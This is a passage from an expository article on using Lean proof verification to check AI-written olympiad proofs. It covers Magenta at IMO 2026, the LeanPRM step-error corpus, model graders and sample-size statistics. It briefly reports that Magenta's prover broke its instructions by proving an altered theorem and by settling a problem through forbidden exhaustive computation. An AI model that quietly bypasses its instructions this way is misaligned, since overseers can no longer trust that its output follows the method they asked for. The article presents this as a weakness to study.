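In Problem 1, which is about lines through points in a triangular grid, human solutions typically use the fact that a line can cross at most two sides of a triangle. This is obvious from a picture, and a grader is unlikely to ask for a proof, but it is awkward to state and justify in Lean. Aristotle avoided it by finding an algebraic proof about permutations that leave no element in its original place. Achim and colleagues say this proof is unlike most human proofs they saw. A proof-level check of an ordinary solution would have to formalize the fact about triangles, and that step would take much of the effort.

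Aristotle made a smaller change of the same kind in its proof of Problem 5. It first proved an upper bound with calculus, by finding where an expression is largest, and later replaced this argument with `nlinarith`, a single tactic for inequalities. Both versions prove the bound, but only the first would help someone check the calculus in a written proof.

Problem 2, on plane geometry, sits apart from the others. Mathlib had too little support for olympiad geometry, so both companies used separate programs that derive facts about a figure from a fixed list of rules. ByteDance's engine solved the problem in two seconds once a person had put it into the engine's own language. (Harmonic lists its public repository as containing Lean proofs of all five problems, although its geometry solver works outside Lean.)

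### The missing Lean check of the graded proofs

Nobody appears to have published a Lean translation of the solutions OpenAI or DeepMind submitted, or of any other set of human-marked olympiad proofs. A translation in a personal repository would be easy to miss, but a published failure rate would probably have drawn attention.

In Asher's thread, one participant asked how hard it would be to autoformalise one of OpenAI's solutions. Nobody there pursued the question, and much of the discussion was about whether informal proofs belonged on a Lean forum. Another participant, Shreyas Srinivas, objected that OpenAI had released no formally verified proofs and that no IMO organiser had vetted the written ones.

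OpenAI researcher Noam Brown wrote in a post, quoted by Willison, that the IMO had invited the company to a Lean version of the contest about two months beforehand. OpenAI declined because it was working on reasoning in ordinary language. If it had accepted, it might have produced a second set of solutions, but these would not necessarily have verified the first.

The Lean proofs from Harmonic and ByteDance can still reveal a wrong final answer in a written proof. Four of the five problems ask for an answer, and a faithful Lean proof establishes which answer is right. But graders already had the official answers, and a wrong answer is the error they are least likely to miss.

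### An earlier paired test on olympiad lemmas

The closest thing to a direct comparison uses fragments of olympiad proofs. Yousefzadeh, Cao and Ospanov (2024), in *A Lean Dataset for International Math Olympiad*, wrote Lean proofs for 13 IMO problems and broke them into 1,329 lemmas. One easy lemma is that if two integers have the product 11, the first must be 1, −1, 11 or −11. A later version of the paper tests o3-mini, a small OpenAI model from January 2025.

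For each lemma, o3-mini received the formal statement and had to explain its approach in prose and write a proof in Lean. If the Lean proof failed, the model received the error messages and tried again, up to ten times. The team then reviewed the results by hand and recorded whether the prose proof was correct, whether Lean accepted the formal one, and whether the two followed the same approach.

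The prose proof was correct for 75.5 percent of the lemmas. Lean accepted a formal proof for 23.8 percent, or 316 lemmas. The prose and formal proofs took matching approaches for 96.4 percent, including cases where Lean rejected the formal proof.

About 1,003 lemmas had a correct prose proof. Even if all 316 successes in Lean were among them, at least 687 lemmas with correct prose proofs had no working Lean proof. Treating a failure in Lean as a sign of a bad prose proof would therefore have been wrong for at least 68 percent of the correct ones.

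Most of these failures came from writing Lean. The reviewers found a wrong approach, meaning false steps or steps that did not lead to the conclusion, for 20.4 percent of all lemmas. They found what the team called minor errors, such as giving the wrong inputs to a suitable Mathlib theorem, for 75.1 percent. (One proof could have several kinds of error.) The success rate rose from 6.0 percent at the first try to 18.4 percent after five rounds of feedback and 23.8 percent after ten. This fourfold increase probably came more from correcting the Lean code than from improving the mathematics.

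More than half of the 1,329 lemmas come from two problems, and many differ only in how much of the argument the model may assume, so they are not independent trials. The test also doesn't measure whether correct steps combine into a correct proof, which is where long proofs often go wrong.

These numbers are out of date. The best prover in that comparison, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, proved 39.3 percent of the lemmas. By July 2025, *Seed-Prover* reported that ByteDance's prover had completely proved 121 of 155 past IMO problems. Current models would surely fail far less often if the comparison were repeated, though the improvement would probably be uneven across subjects. ByteDance's prover succeeded on 72 of 85 algebra problems but only 7 of 14 in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. A study that reported only the proofs it managed to translate would provide little evidence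 about subjects where Lean is hard to use.

#### A proof that people had called correct

In 2023, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft reported that GPT-4 could write a correct informal proof of Problem 2 from the 2022 IMO. When Yousefzadeh and colleagues wrote their own Lean proof of that problem, it became obvious that GPT-4's proof lacked a crucial step.

Here people had accepted a proof, and formalising the same problem exposed a gap. But those people were researchers writing about a model, not graders using a marking scheme, and one case can't show how often this happens. The team did not need to translate GPT-4's text to find the gap, because a complete argument showed them what the shorter one left out. A careful coordinator with the official solution might have seen it too.

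### What a handful of problems can show

Suppose somebody translated the five proofs from one lab, step by step, and Lean confirmed all of them. Let p be the share of such accepted proofs that would fail in the long run. If failures are independent, the chance that all five pass is (1 − p)⁵. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5 percent:

(1 − p)⁵ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 0.45

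Five clean results out of five would thus be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 45 percent. The same calculation for other numbers of proofs shows how slowly the bound comes down:

| Accepted proofs checked, all confirmed | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 4 (one lab, without geometry) | 53% |
| 5 (one lab) | 45% |
| 10 (both labs, if independent) | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 149 | 2% |
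| 299 | 1% |

The row for ten proofs is generous, because both labs solved the same five problems and may have made similar mistakes on them. The rough estimate from the Open Proof Corpus is that about 12 percent of the proofs a single judge passes are wrong. At that rate, five proofs would all be sound about 53 percent of the time (0.88⁵), so a perfect result would be only weak evidence against that rate. A single failure among the five would also leave the error rate very uncertain, since the usual 95 percent interval for one failure in five runs from about 0.5 to 72 percent.

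The five problems are not a random sample of olympiad mathematics. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that they were no harder than problems AI systems could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than any problem a system had solved. If models make more subtle errors near the limit of their ability, results on these five would understate the failure rate on harder problems.

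Comparing two models takes far more proofs. Suppose 2 percent of one model's accepted proofs are wrong, and 5 percent of another's. A study should have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference, and only a 5 percent chance of announcing one when the two rates are equal. The standard formula gives the number of proofs needed from each model:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.95) / (0.05 − 0.02)² ≈ 585

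The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal-distribution values for a 5 percent significance level and 80 percent power. The next bracket measures how much the two counts vary by chance. Because the formula divides by 0.03², small differences take many proofs to detect. The IMO is held once a year, so a model that solved five problems each time would need 117 years to supply its 585 proofs.

Asking a model for 117 proofs of each of the five problems would give the required 585 proofs, but they would not be independent, because proofs of the same problem tend to fail at the same place. If the correlation between two such proofs were only 0.1, the 585 proofs would give about as much information as 46 independent ones (585 divided by 1 + 116 × 0.1).

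The Open Proof Corpus already contains roughly 2,200 proofs that human judges accepted. That is plenty for a useful bound on the overall failure rate, and possibly enough to compare the strongest models in the corpus.

False alarms could easily obscure the result of such a study, however. Suppose, for illustration, that a Lean-based check confirms none of the wrong proofs and fails to confirm 20 percent of the sound ones. Out of 585 proofs from the model with the 5 percent error rate, it would leave about 140 unconfirmed, of which 29 would be wrong. Out of 585 from the model with the 2 percent rate, it would leave about 126 unconfirmed, of which 12 would be wrong. The two totals are too close to tell the models apart, so people would have to read all 266 unconfirmed proofs to find the 41 wrong ones.

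## IMO 2026: Lean-verified solutions whose written proofs were incomplete

In *MAGENTA*, Leang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a single system that produced written solutions and Lean-verified proofs for all six IMO 2026 problems. One model wrote a solution in prose, and another used it as a plan for proving the result in Lean. The team found that the written solutions and the Lean proofs did not fully match.

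### From a written solution to a Lean proof

Magenta divides the work among several models. A *reasoner* writes a solution with a final answer, and a *formaliser* turns the problem and that answer into a Lean statement. A *statement judge* compares the Lean statement with the original problem. If the judge accepts the statement, a *prover* writes the Lean proof. If the proof fails, an *error judge* checks whether the error is in the mathematics or the Lean code.

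For the IMO, the reasoner was K2-Horizon-7B, which has 7 billion parameters. Leang and colleagues call it the smallest reported reasoner to solve all six problems. But it had help from much larger models, including the prover, Leanstral 1.5, which has 119 billion parameters.

The team prints one complete run, on a problem from the 2026 AIME, an American contest with whole-number answers. The problem asks how many rearrangements of six objects return every object to its original place when applied six times in a row. The reasoner misread six applications as seven and answered 1 instead of 396, because only the rearrangement that moves nothing works with seven.

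The formaliser wrote a Lean statement with six applications and the answer 1. The statement judge was right to approve it, because its instructions are to check that the statement matches the problem and the proposed answer, and to ignore whether the answer is correct. A faithful statement of a wrong answer is false and has no Lean proof, so the error should show up at the next stage.

The prover then repeated the reasoner's mistake and wrote a proof of a different theorem, about seven applications. Magenta uses *SafeVerify* to reject any proof whose theorem differs from the approved statement. SafeVerify also rejects proofs that use `sorry`, new axioms or `native_decide`, a tactic that relies on compiled code instead of the kernel. The error judge attributed the failure to the mathematics, so the reasoner received the failed attempt and the error message and solved the problem again. This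 time it interpreted the problem correctly and got 396, and Lean accepted the new proof.

When the error judge instead attributes the error to the Lean code, Magenta keeps the solution and the statement and reruns only the prover. It allows up to 32 solutions per problem, 512 statements per answer and 4,096 proofs per statement.

The error judge's verdicts are only a language model's opinions, and it is instructed to attribute errors to the code whenever the evidence is ambiguous. On the 30 problems of AIME 2026, it attributed errors to the small reasoner's mathematics 14 times. In four of these cases, the reasoner had misread or miscopied something, as when 17017 became 107017. In two others, the prover had repeatedly failed to repair its code within the rules, which doesn't establish that the mathematics was wrong.

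### Does the Lean proof follow the written one?

The team instructs the prover to formalise the supplied reasoning "without correcting, replacing, or bypassing its mathematics". The prover may add only the bookkeeping that Lean needs, and must not silently repair a false or insufficient solution.

If the prover always followed the instruction, a gap in the written solution would stop the Lean proof, and Magenta would be close to a proof-level check. But nothing in the main loop enforces the instruction. SafeVerify compares the theorem with the approved statement and looks for forbidden constructs, but it does not compare the Lean proof with the written solution.

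In the AIME run, the accepted Lean proof clearly breaks the prompt's rule against exhaustive computation, which allows it only if the written solution uses it. The corrected solution sorts the rearrangements into eight types, counts each type and adds up the counts. The Lean proof instead ends with `decide`, which here checks all 720 rearrangements. It therefore confirms the answer, 396, but not the written argument, and it would still have been accepted if the reasoner had made two counting errors that cancelled out.

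### Certificates for the wrong statement

Magenta also writes its own formal statements, whereas people wrote them for Aristotle and Seed-Prover, so unfaithful statements are a greater danger here.

To measure the danger, Leang and colleagues switched off the statement judge and let the prover work on the first statement that compiled. They ran this version on the 30 AIME problems, each of which has a known answer. Magenta returned 11 certificates, and 5 of them (45.5 percent) certified a wrong answer. With the judge on, the same set-up returned 19 certificates, all with the right answer. (In the main experiment, Magenta verified all 30. For these tests the team ran the problems in batches to save computation.)

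Three of the five false certificates proved a weakened goal or one with the answer built in. For example, suppose the answer given to "How many primes are there below 100?" is 24 (the correct answer is 25), and the Lean statement asserts only that some whole number equals 24. That statement is true, so Lean will accept a one-line proof of it. Of the remaining two, one dropped an essential part of the problem and the other mistranslated the geometry.

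The judge also increased the number of problems solved, probably because many unfaithful statements are false or unprovable and waste the prover's time.

The 45.5 percent is a rough figure because it comes from only 5 out of 11, which gives a usual 95 percent interval of about 17 to 77 percent. It also counts only wrong answers, so it misses any certificate with the right answer but an unfaithful statement. The same test would not work on Problems 1, 2 and 6 of IMO 2026, which ask only for a proof and so have no answer to compare.

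Human reviewers can look for unfaithful statements directly, and *Beyond Compilation* reports several such audits. An agent built on GPT-5.2, with access to search and Lean's error messages, translated the study's 227 textbook statements into Lean, and 198 of the translations compiled. Two language models judged these and rejected 67. Three people then reviewed every rejected translation, and the majority judged 54 unfaithful and 13 faithful.

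The model judges made fewer mistakes when they accepted a translation. An expert checked 70 of the agent's translations that both judges had accepted and found 3 unfaithful. If that sample is typical, about 60 of the 198 compiling translations, or 30 percent, changed the meaning. The rate was lower for Aristotle: the three reviewers found that 6 of its 53 compiling translations, or 11 percent, were unfaithful.

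These rates are for university-level theorems, which differ from olympiad problems in vocabulary and difficulty. They also depend on the reviewers, who sometimes disagreed. One disputed translation concerned the map that sends x to the pair (x, 1). The Lean statement asserted only that the map is injective, because the map's type in Mathlib already guarantees that it is a homomorphism. Two reviewers rejected the translation and one accepted it.

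Newer models appear to make far fewer such errors. GPT-5.2, acting as the judge, rejected 54 compiling translations by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Two models then reviewed those 54 and classified only 4 as real translation errors, but one of the reviewers was Opus 5.5, which was partly checking its own work. Nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 had accepted. Even so, the 45.5 percent from Magenta's older, specialised formaliser is probably a poor guide to how current general models would perform.

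A statement judge is also easier to check than a grader of proofs, because it compares two short texts that a person who doubts its verdict can read in a few minutes. But Leang and colleagues print no Lean statements for the IMO problems, so readers have to rely on the judge.

### Six certificates and a mismatch

On IMO 2026, Magenta needed an average of 5.7 correction rounds per problem, or about 34 in total. These figures count only the rounds in which the reasoner had to revise its mathematics, and exclude additional repairs to the Lean code. Problems 3 and 6 took the most work.

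For comparison, the team replaced the corrections with independent attempts that did not use earlier errors. With 8 to 16 attempts per problem, this version produced a verified proof for only one of the six problems. Leang and colleagues conclude that feedback from Lean leads to proofs that repeated sampling does not produce.

The comparison may favour Magenta. On AIME, the independent attempts seem to have been new Lean proofs for the reasoner's first answer, because the team attributes the only failure there to a wrong first answer, which further proofs could not correct. If the IMO test worked the same way, the one success in six may mostly reflect how rarely the small reasoner's first solution was good enough. A fairer test would have let the reasoner start over on each attempt.

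Even after all the checks had passed, Leang and colleagues saw a gap between the written solutions and the formal statements and proofs. For the IMO, they added a final judge, a 375-billion-parameter model from the same family as the reasoner. It compared the written solution with the Lean proof and returned `incomplete_proof` if they differed in substance, for instance if the written solution contained an argument missing from the Lean proof. A solution counted as complete only if it passed both Lean and this judge. The team says the judge's feedback made the written solutions substantially more complete.

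The paper does not report how many Lean-verified solutions the judge sent back, so the share with inadequate written proofs is unknown. It shows only that the judge sent some back and that six final texts passed the filter.

The judge also seems better suited to catching arguments that the prose has and the Lean proof lacks, because its instructions single these out. A gap in the written proof is the reverse, a justification that the Lean proof has and the prose lacks. A careful judge would treat that as a substantive mismatch too, but a lenient one could attribute it to the extra detail Lean usually requires.

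Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, marked the final solutions with several reference solutions and instructions to score against the official marking scheme. A former IMO medallist with access to national score predictions marked them independently. Leang and colleagues publish neither set of marks, so the six solutions can't count as accepted proofs, even though a person graded them.

### A lemma cited for more than it states

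Leang and colleagues print the written solutions, and the one for Problem 1 has a small flaw of a kind that graders and Lean treat very differently.

The problem starts with 2026 integers greater than 1 on a blackboard. A move replaces two numbers m and n, both greater than 1, with g, their greatest common divisor, and h, their least common multiple divided by g. For example, 4 and 6 become 2 and 6. Part (a) is to prove that the moves always come to an end with exactly one number greater than 1 on the board.

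The solution tracks two quantities. N is how many numbers on the board are greater than 1, and P is the product of all the numbers. Lemma 1 states that a move never increases N, and that if N stays the same, P gets smaller. Its proof goes through the possible cases:

- If m and n have no common factor, they become 1 and mn, so N falls by one.
- If m and n are equal, they become m and 1, so N again falls by one.
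- Otherwise both new numbers are greater than 1, so N stays the same and P falls.

Since N and P are whole numbers, the moves must stop. At that point at most one number is greater than 1, because two such numbers would allow another move. The remaining step is to rule out a final board on which every number is 1. The solution's argument is that "each move can decrease N by at most one (Lemma 1)" and that no move is possible once N is 1, so N never reaches 0.

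But the statement of Lemma 1 does not include that bound. It rules out an increase in N but does not limit how far N can fall, so it allows a drop from 2 to 0 in a single move, which the solution has to exclude. The bound is true, and the three cases in the lemma's *proof* establish it.

In prose this makes almost no difference, because the reader has just seen the cases. In Lean it stops a literal translation, because later steps can use a lemma's statement but cannot look inside its proof. Reduced to the numbers involved, the step looks like this, with `Nb` and `Nc` for N before and after a move:

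```lean
example (Nb Nc : ℕ) (two : 2 ≤ Nb)
    (lemma_1 : Nc ≤ Nb) : 1 ≤ Nc := by
  omega
```

The assumption `two` is there because a move needs two numbers greater than 1. `omega` is a tactic for linear arithmetic with whole numbers, and it fails here because Nb = 2 and Nc = 0 satisfy both assumptions. The second half of Lemma 1, about P, doesn't help because it applies only when N stays the same. Changing `lemma_1` to `Nb ≤ Nc + 1` makes `omega` succeed.

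The repair is easy. One can either add the bound to the statement of Lemma 1, whose proof already covers it, or note that g times h equals the least common multiple of m and n, which is greater than 1, so g and h cannot both be 1.

A grader would probably deduct nothing. The missing fact appears a few lines before the solution needs it, and mathematicians often cite a lemma when they mean something from its proof. The rubric that Ospanov and colleagues print for model graders allows six points for an almost correct solution with "small gaps in logic", but it is hard to call this a gap when the text contains the justification. That rubric is not an official IMO scheme, and an unusually strict reader could still object to the citation. The case analysis also leaves no doubt that the writer knew why the claim is true, which is what Evan Chen advises graders to decide.

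A failed Lean check at this step would therefore be a false alarm, though someone who insisted that citing a lemma invokes only its statement could call it a gap. Such questions may well be common, so any study that counts failures in accepted proofs would have to settle them before it started.

Magenta's prompt is unclear about this case too. It allows the prover to do bookkeeping but not to make silent repairs, and strengthening the lemma could count as either. Leang and colleagues do not print the Lean proofs for the IMO, so readers cannot see what the prover did.

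The same solution has another harmless flaw that would stop a literal translation into Lean. It first describes the board as a list of integers *greater than 1*, then switches to positive integers a few lines later without comment. A move on 2 and 3 puts a 1 on the board, so a Lean version with the first description built into its types would fail at the first such move.

The solution to Problem 6 gives a wrong reason for a true claim. It defines a number as *good* if it shares a factor with every term of the sequence, and near the end it says a certain term is good "because the sequence is strictly increasing". The claim actually follows from the solution's first lemma, which shows that any two terms share a factor. A reader who remembers the lemma will barely notice the error, but someone translating the proof into Lean using only the stated reason would get stuck.

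The solution to Problem 2, a geometry problem, is easier to check in Lean than by hand. It places the triangle in coordinates and combines three long equations into a fourth, giving the result "after collecting terms" without showing the expansion. The identity is correct, but a human grader has to multiply out dozens of terms to confirm it or else trust the writer. In Lean, `ring` can check it in one line. Using coordinates also avoids the diagram-based geometry for which both companies needed separate programs in 2025.

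### Human marks for other systems at IMO 2026

Several other systems attempted the 2026 problems, and people were involved in marking most of them, though not always in the same way.

| System | Who marked the written solutions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra | Official IMO graders | 30 points out of 42 |
| Xiaohongshu's dots-note-3.0 | IMO organisers, according to the company | Full marks |
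| Huawei's Celia | Company's own claim | Full marks |
| Claude Fable 5, in AutoFyn's test | Another model; three past medallists reviewed its audits | All six problems |
| GLM 5.2, run with AutoFyn | Another model; three past medallists reviewed its audits | 32.0 points out of 42 |
| Magenta with K2-Horizon-7B | Codex and one former medallist | Marks not published |

*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* reports that official graders gave four of Nemotron's proofs the full seven points and gave its proofs for Problems 3 and 6 one point each. The total was one point above the gold-medal cutoff. Nemotron used no proof assistant. Two of its own models each judged every proof eight times, and the system accepted a proof only if all 16 judgments were perfect scores. The four proofs that met this standard were the same four that received full marks from the official graders.

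The model judges scored the other two proofs, for Problems 3 and 6, too high. Both Nemotron's own judges and a separate jury of three models estimated a total of about 32 points, and the whole difference from the actual score came from these two problems. The NVIDIA team suspects that the models share a blind spot. The system kept running after the contest and found a better proof of Problem 6. A panel of mathematicians, who did not have the official marking scheme, gave it four points out of seven.

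Model judges can all agree and still be wrong. In a test on 30 other problems, the system accepted 25 proofs, and the separate jury gave one of them zero, although Nemotron's models had given it full marks in all 24 of their judgments. The proof relied on a false claim about symmetry, and an explicit counterexample beat the value it claimed was optimal. A theorem-level check would catch this error, provided the Lean statement was faithful, because no valid proof of the wrong optimum exists.

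The evidence for the human marks is thinner for the highest scores. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026), a newspaper report, credits Xiaohongshu's model with the first perfect score by an AI system. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reports that Huawei also announced full marks. Seven of the 666 human contestants had perfect scores too. If the organisers did grade Xiaohongshu's six solutions, they would be the best set of accepted proofs from 2026 to translate into Lean.

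The *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) tested five models under a harsher scale. A solution received seven points only if the argument was complete, and zero if any necessary step was missing. A model other than the one that wrote the proof audited it, and three past IMO medallists reviewed the audits. A person who reviews an audit may read the proof less closely than one who marks it from scratch, so these marks fall somewhere between human and machine grading. AutoFyn, the software that ran the models, raised GLM 5.2's score from 20.7 points to 32.0. But none of the eighteen runs by models that the report places below the frontier solved Problem 3.

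Official marks also reflect more than one expert's reading, because coordinators use confidential marking schemes and agree on the marks with team leaders and each other. According to *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*, AI company representatives walked around the 2025 closing party with laptops and asked coordinators to evaluate solutions on the spot. The medallist who marked Magenta's solutions presumably had more time but no colleagues to consult. If the 2026 schemes were also confidential, it is unclear what Codex used as the official scheme.

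Human marks for Magenta, which are missing, would be most useful on Problems 3 and 6. Lean accepted proofs of both, while official graders gave Nemotron's attempts one point each and model judges overrated those attempts. High human marks for the small reasoner's long solutions would suggest that the final judge worked as intended. If the marks were low, there would be a documented case of people rejecting the written proof of a Lean-verified theorem.

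## Which steps fail in Lean: the LeanPRM corpus

Magenta's solutions contain only a few steps that would stop a literal translation. The best source of counts is a corpus of model-written proofs in which Lean checked each step. Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) built this corpus, *LeanPRM*, to train small models that check written proofs without using Lean. It has 10,634 informal proofs, 6,370 labelled correct and 4,264 incorrect, with 152,005 labelled steps. No person labelled the proofs or the steps.

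No grader marked these proofs either. The corpus can show what kinds of step fail in Lean, but any claim about what graders miss needs other evidence or remains an inference.

### Prose written alongside Lean

For each informal proof, a language model received a theorem already stated in Lean and wrote prose and Lean together in one pass, pairing each sentence with the line of Lean meant to formalize it. The informal proofs are therefore neither exam-style solutions nor descriptions of finished Lean proofs. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote most of them, and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote an earlier subset. The team started with about 17,800 statements from public collections, two of which, NuminaMath-LEAN and Lean-Workbook, supplied 98 percent of the final corpus.

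The team wanted to collect the model's mistakes, so they never showed it Lean's response. If they had, the model would have repaired its mistakes or given up. They always asked the model for a proof, but told it that a mathematically wrong attempt was acceptable.

Lean then compiled the code, and a second model call read the result. If the code compiled and the prose matched it, every step counted as correct. If the code failed, the model decided whether the mathematics or only the syntax was at fault, and it could patch the syntax once. The model discarded attempts whose prose and Lean code described different mathematics. In an incorrect proof, the first failing step and all later steps are labelled "incorrect", since the later ones build on something unproved. The number of incorrect steps therefore overstates the number of mistakes.

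This comes close to a proof-level check, but the prose is unusual. The prompt required each sentence to correspond to exactly one Lean line, and the full text to read as a standalone proof with no mention of Lean. The team regenerated any attempt whose prose contained a word such as "tactic" or "solver". Even so, one proof opens with a note that the reasoning will be classical so that "decidability of equality" can be used freely, which a contestant would not write.

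Prose written for a checker probably passes more often than ordinary prose. *StepProof* (Hu, Grechuk and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a small language model and Isabelle, another proof assistant. The researchers lightly rewrote 100 number theory proofs to suit step-by-step checking, and the number that passed completely rose from 6 to 12. The increase is what one would expect, but the numbers are small. A solution written for a human grader skips more, so its steps would presumably fail more often than those in LeanPRM.

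Forty percent of the proofs in the corpus are incorrect, but this share mostly reflects the choice of problems. Of the proofs from NuminaMath, 75 percent are incorrect, compared with only 6 percent of those from Lean-Workbook. The team had picked the NuminaMath statements from a tier that another model had rated hard. The 40 percent figure therefore can't be used to estimate how often accepted proofs are incorrect.

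### Ten classes of failure

The second model call also assigned the first failing step to one of ten classes, six of which describe mathematical errors. The definitions below are from LeanPRM, and the examples are invented.

- An *unjustified assumption* is a claim that the preceding steps do not support. A solution shows that a function with f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) satisfies f(x) = cx for all rational x, then uses the formula for all real x.
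- An *invalid inequality bound* has the wrong direction or no justification. From a + b = 2, a solution concludes that ab ≥ 1, although the correct bound is ab ≤ 1.
- A *wrong witness or construction* is an example that lacks the required property. Asked for n consecutive composite numbers, a solution offers n! + 1 up to n! + n. This fails for n = 3, because 3! + 1 = 7 is prime.
- A *missing case or side condition* is one that the argument needs and leaves out. From x(x − y) = 3(x − y), a solution concludes that x = 3 and forgets that x and y could be equal.
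- A *faulty algebraic identity* is a false manipulation, such as (a + b)³ = a³ + b³ + 3ab, where the last term should be 3ab(a + b).
- A *modular or divisibility error* is a mistake about remainders or factors. A solution cancels the 6 in 6a ≡ 6b (mod 9) and concludes that a ≡ b (mod 9). Since 6 and 9 share the factor 3, it follows only that a ≡ b (mod 3).

The other four classes are meant for failures of the Lean code: a library theorem applied where its conditions do not hold as stated, a substitution in the wrong direction, a tactic used on a goal it cannot prove, and any other failure of the code. In one attempt, the model had to prove that 2^d − 1 divides 2^n − 1 whenever d divides n. It correctly used the fact that x − y divides x^m − y^m, but the Lean line called the corresponding theorem in a form that Mathlib did not accept.

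| Class of the first failing step | Share of all failures | Judged sound in the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Unjustified assumption | 21.3% | 13 of 30 |
| Invalid inequality bound | 11.3% | 13 of 30 |
| Wrong witness, missing case, faulty algebra, and modular or divisibility error | about 32% together, none above 11.3% | not audited by class |
| Tactic asked to prove too much | 13.4% | 23 of 30 |
| Residual class | 9.5% | 26 of 30 |
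| Theorem misapplied | 9.2% | 26 of 30 |
| Substitution in the wrong direction | 2.7% | 28 of 30 |

These shares describe an earlier pool of 13,007 attempts, about half of which had failed in Lean. The team then dropped the formalisation failures, by its count 35.8 percent of all failures, which left the final 10,634 proofs. The four classes in the table add up to 34.8 percent, possibly because the model left some failures unclassified. Among the remaining errors, unjustified assumptions make up about a third and invalid bounds somewhat more than a sixth.

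The classes record where Lean stopped, which is not always where the reasoning went wrong. One theorem asks for a number n above an arbitrary bound N with a certain divisibility property. The attempted proof used n = 1, which is a wrong witness, but Lean accepted that line because any number can be proposed as a witness. Lean stopped two lines later, where the proof had to show that 1 is greater than N, and the model classified the error as invalid inequality bounds. The frequencies of neighbouring classes are therefore only approximate.

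### The blind audits

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues checked the labels with another model, Claude Opus 5, without showing it the labels. In the first audit, it read 100 proofs from the unfiltered pool and named the first incorrect or unjustified step in each, if it found one. It gave a usable answer for 99 proofs. It disputed one of the 52 proofs labelled correct and found no error in 20 of the 47 labelled incorrect.

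A pass in Lean is good evidence that the written proof is sound if the prose matches the code. It isn't quite a guarantee, since the team found a training proof labelled correct that contains `sorry`. A failure in Lean is much weaker evidence that the written proof has an error.

The second audit was meant to locate the disagreement. Opus 5 read 30 flagged steps from each of six classes and judged whether a strong grader would accept each step as true and adequately justified. It judged 77 to 93 percent of the steps sound in the four formalisation-side classes, so the team removed those classes. These rates imply that at least 43 percent of the original failures were false alarms by Opus 5's standard, even if every flagged step in the four unaudited classes was wrong.

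The filter did not remove all of them. Opus 5 also judged as sound 13 of 30 steps labeled unjustified assumptions and 13 of 30 labeled invalid bounds. The combined rate is 43 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 31 to 57 percent. If the rate is similar in the other mathematical classes, Opus 5 would accept the step labeled as the first error in more than 1,800 of the 4,264 incorrect proofs.

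Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues attribute the problem to the model that separates mathematical errors from failures of the Lean code, because it may mislabel some borderline steps. Their labels also mark the first step that is not justified, even if it is true. Two of their rules may make the problem worse. The second model is not allowed to swap a tactic or add a hint, so it can't repair a true step that only needed a stronger tactic, and it may then label the step a mathematical error. And if a proof stops before its conclusion, the rules put the error on its last step, even if that step is harmless. One attempt to find two numbers at which a sum of quadratics vanishes ends at step 19, which only defines S as the sum of some coefficients. The proof is clearly unfinished, but an auditor who is asked only about the definition could fairly call it sound.

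The auditor, Opus 5, comes from the same family as the models that wrote the proofs and may miss the same errors. When the team gave it that entire 19-step attempt, it accepted every step, as did three other commercial models. The team also compared its verdicts with human marks on IMO-GradingBench, a set of about 1,000 marked proofs of 30 IMO-level problems. Its verdict matched the human one 81.8 percent of the time, averaging the rates for proofs with full marks and proofs without.

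Model judges score some proofs too high and others too low. Gonzalez and colleagues found that a model would identify a fatal error in a proof and still give generous credit. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), a grader built on OpenAI's o3 scored 10.8 percent of solutions more than one point too high and 12.2 percent more than one point too low. It sometimes gave too much credit to solutions that looked complete, with the expected sections and lemmas, but had a false central claim.

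Model judges also sometimes flag errors in correct proofs. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), two experts reviewed 29 errors that a Claude Opus model had flagged in model-written proofs and overturned three. The model had compared the proofs with a longer human one and counted a missing case about cubes as an error, although the shorter proofs did not need that case.

The figure of 13 out of 30 could therefore be too high or too low. People could read the same 60 steps in a few days, and their verdicts would be better evidence than another model's.

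### What graders are likely to overlook

Studies of proof errors mostly list the errors that graders caught. In *Brains vs. Bytes* (2025), evaluators examined olympiad solutions by models such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1. Wrong solutions typically contained blatantly false statements, conclusions drawn from a few examples, or a method proposed without any argument that it works. A trained grader is unlikely to accept many solutions with these flaws. The errors left in accepted proofs are presumably subtler, especially now that models write better.

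The most direct evidence of judges overlooking errors comes from the proofs in the Open Proof Corpus on which two judges disagreed, usually because one had missed an error. Dekoninck and colleagues do not classify these errors. But there should be roughly 50 such proofs, each with the judges' written reasons, and somebody could sort the errors into LeanPRM's classes in a few days. The sample would still exclude errors that both judges missed.

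Until then, one can only estimate which classes are likely to get past a grader.

#### Claims without support

Unjustified assumptions are probably the errors most likely to get past a human grader. They are the largest class of mathematical error in LeanPRM, and a grader who knows that a claim is true may supply the reason without noticing that the proof omits it. Graders do catch many of them, such as the steps wrongly called trivial that Petrov and colleagues reported. *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* (2025) includes "Vague Argument" as a separate class in its list of error types for model judges, covering proofs that rely on intuition, a diagram or the word "obvious".

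A proof may use a lemma in a stronger form than the one it proved, with no word like "obvious" to alert the reader to the gap. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a solution to Problem 6 of IMO 2024. An early lemma shows that a set S cannot contain both d and −d, but a later step uses it as if all nonzero elements of S had the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first condition but not the second. Magenta also used its Lemma 1 loosely, but this was harmless because the lemma's proof covered the extra fact.

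Barkallah and colleagues found the error with a method that borrows ideas from Lean but doesn't use Lean itself. A model rewrites the proof as separate modules, each with its assumptions, conclusion and argument in prose. The model then checks each module on its own and may use only the *stated* conclusions of the others. A human grader who reads straight through and only half remembers an earlier lemma can miss a step that relies on more than the lemma states.

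#### Cases left out

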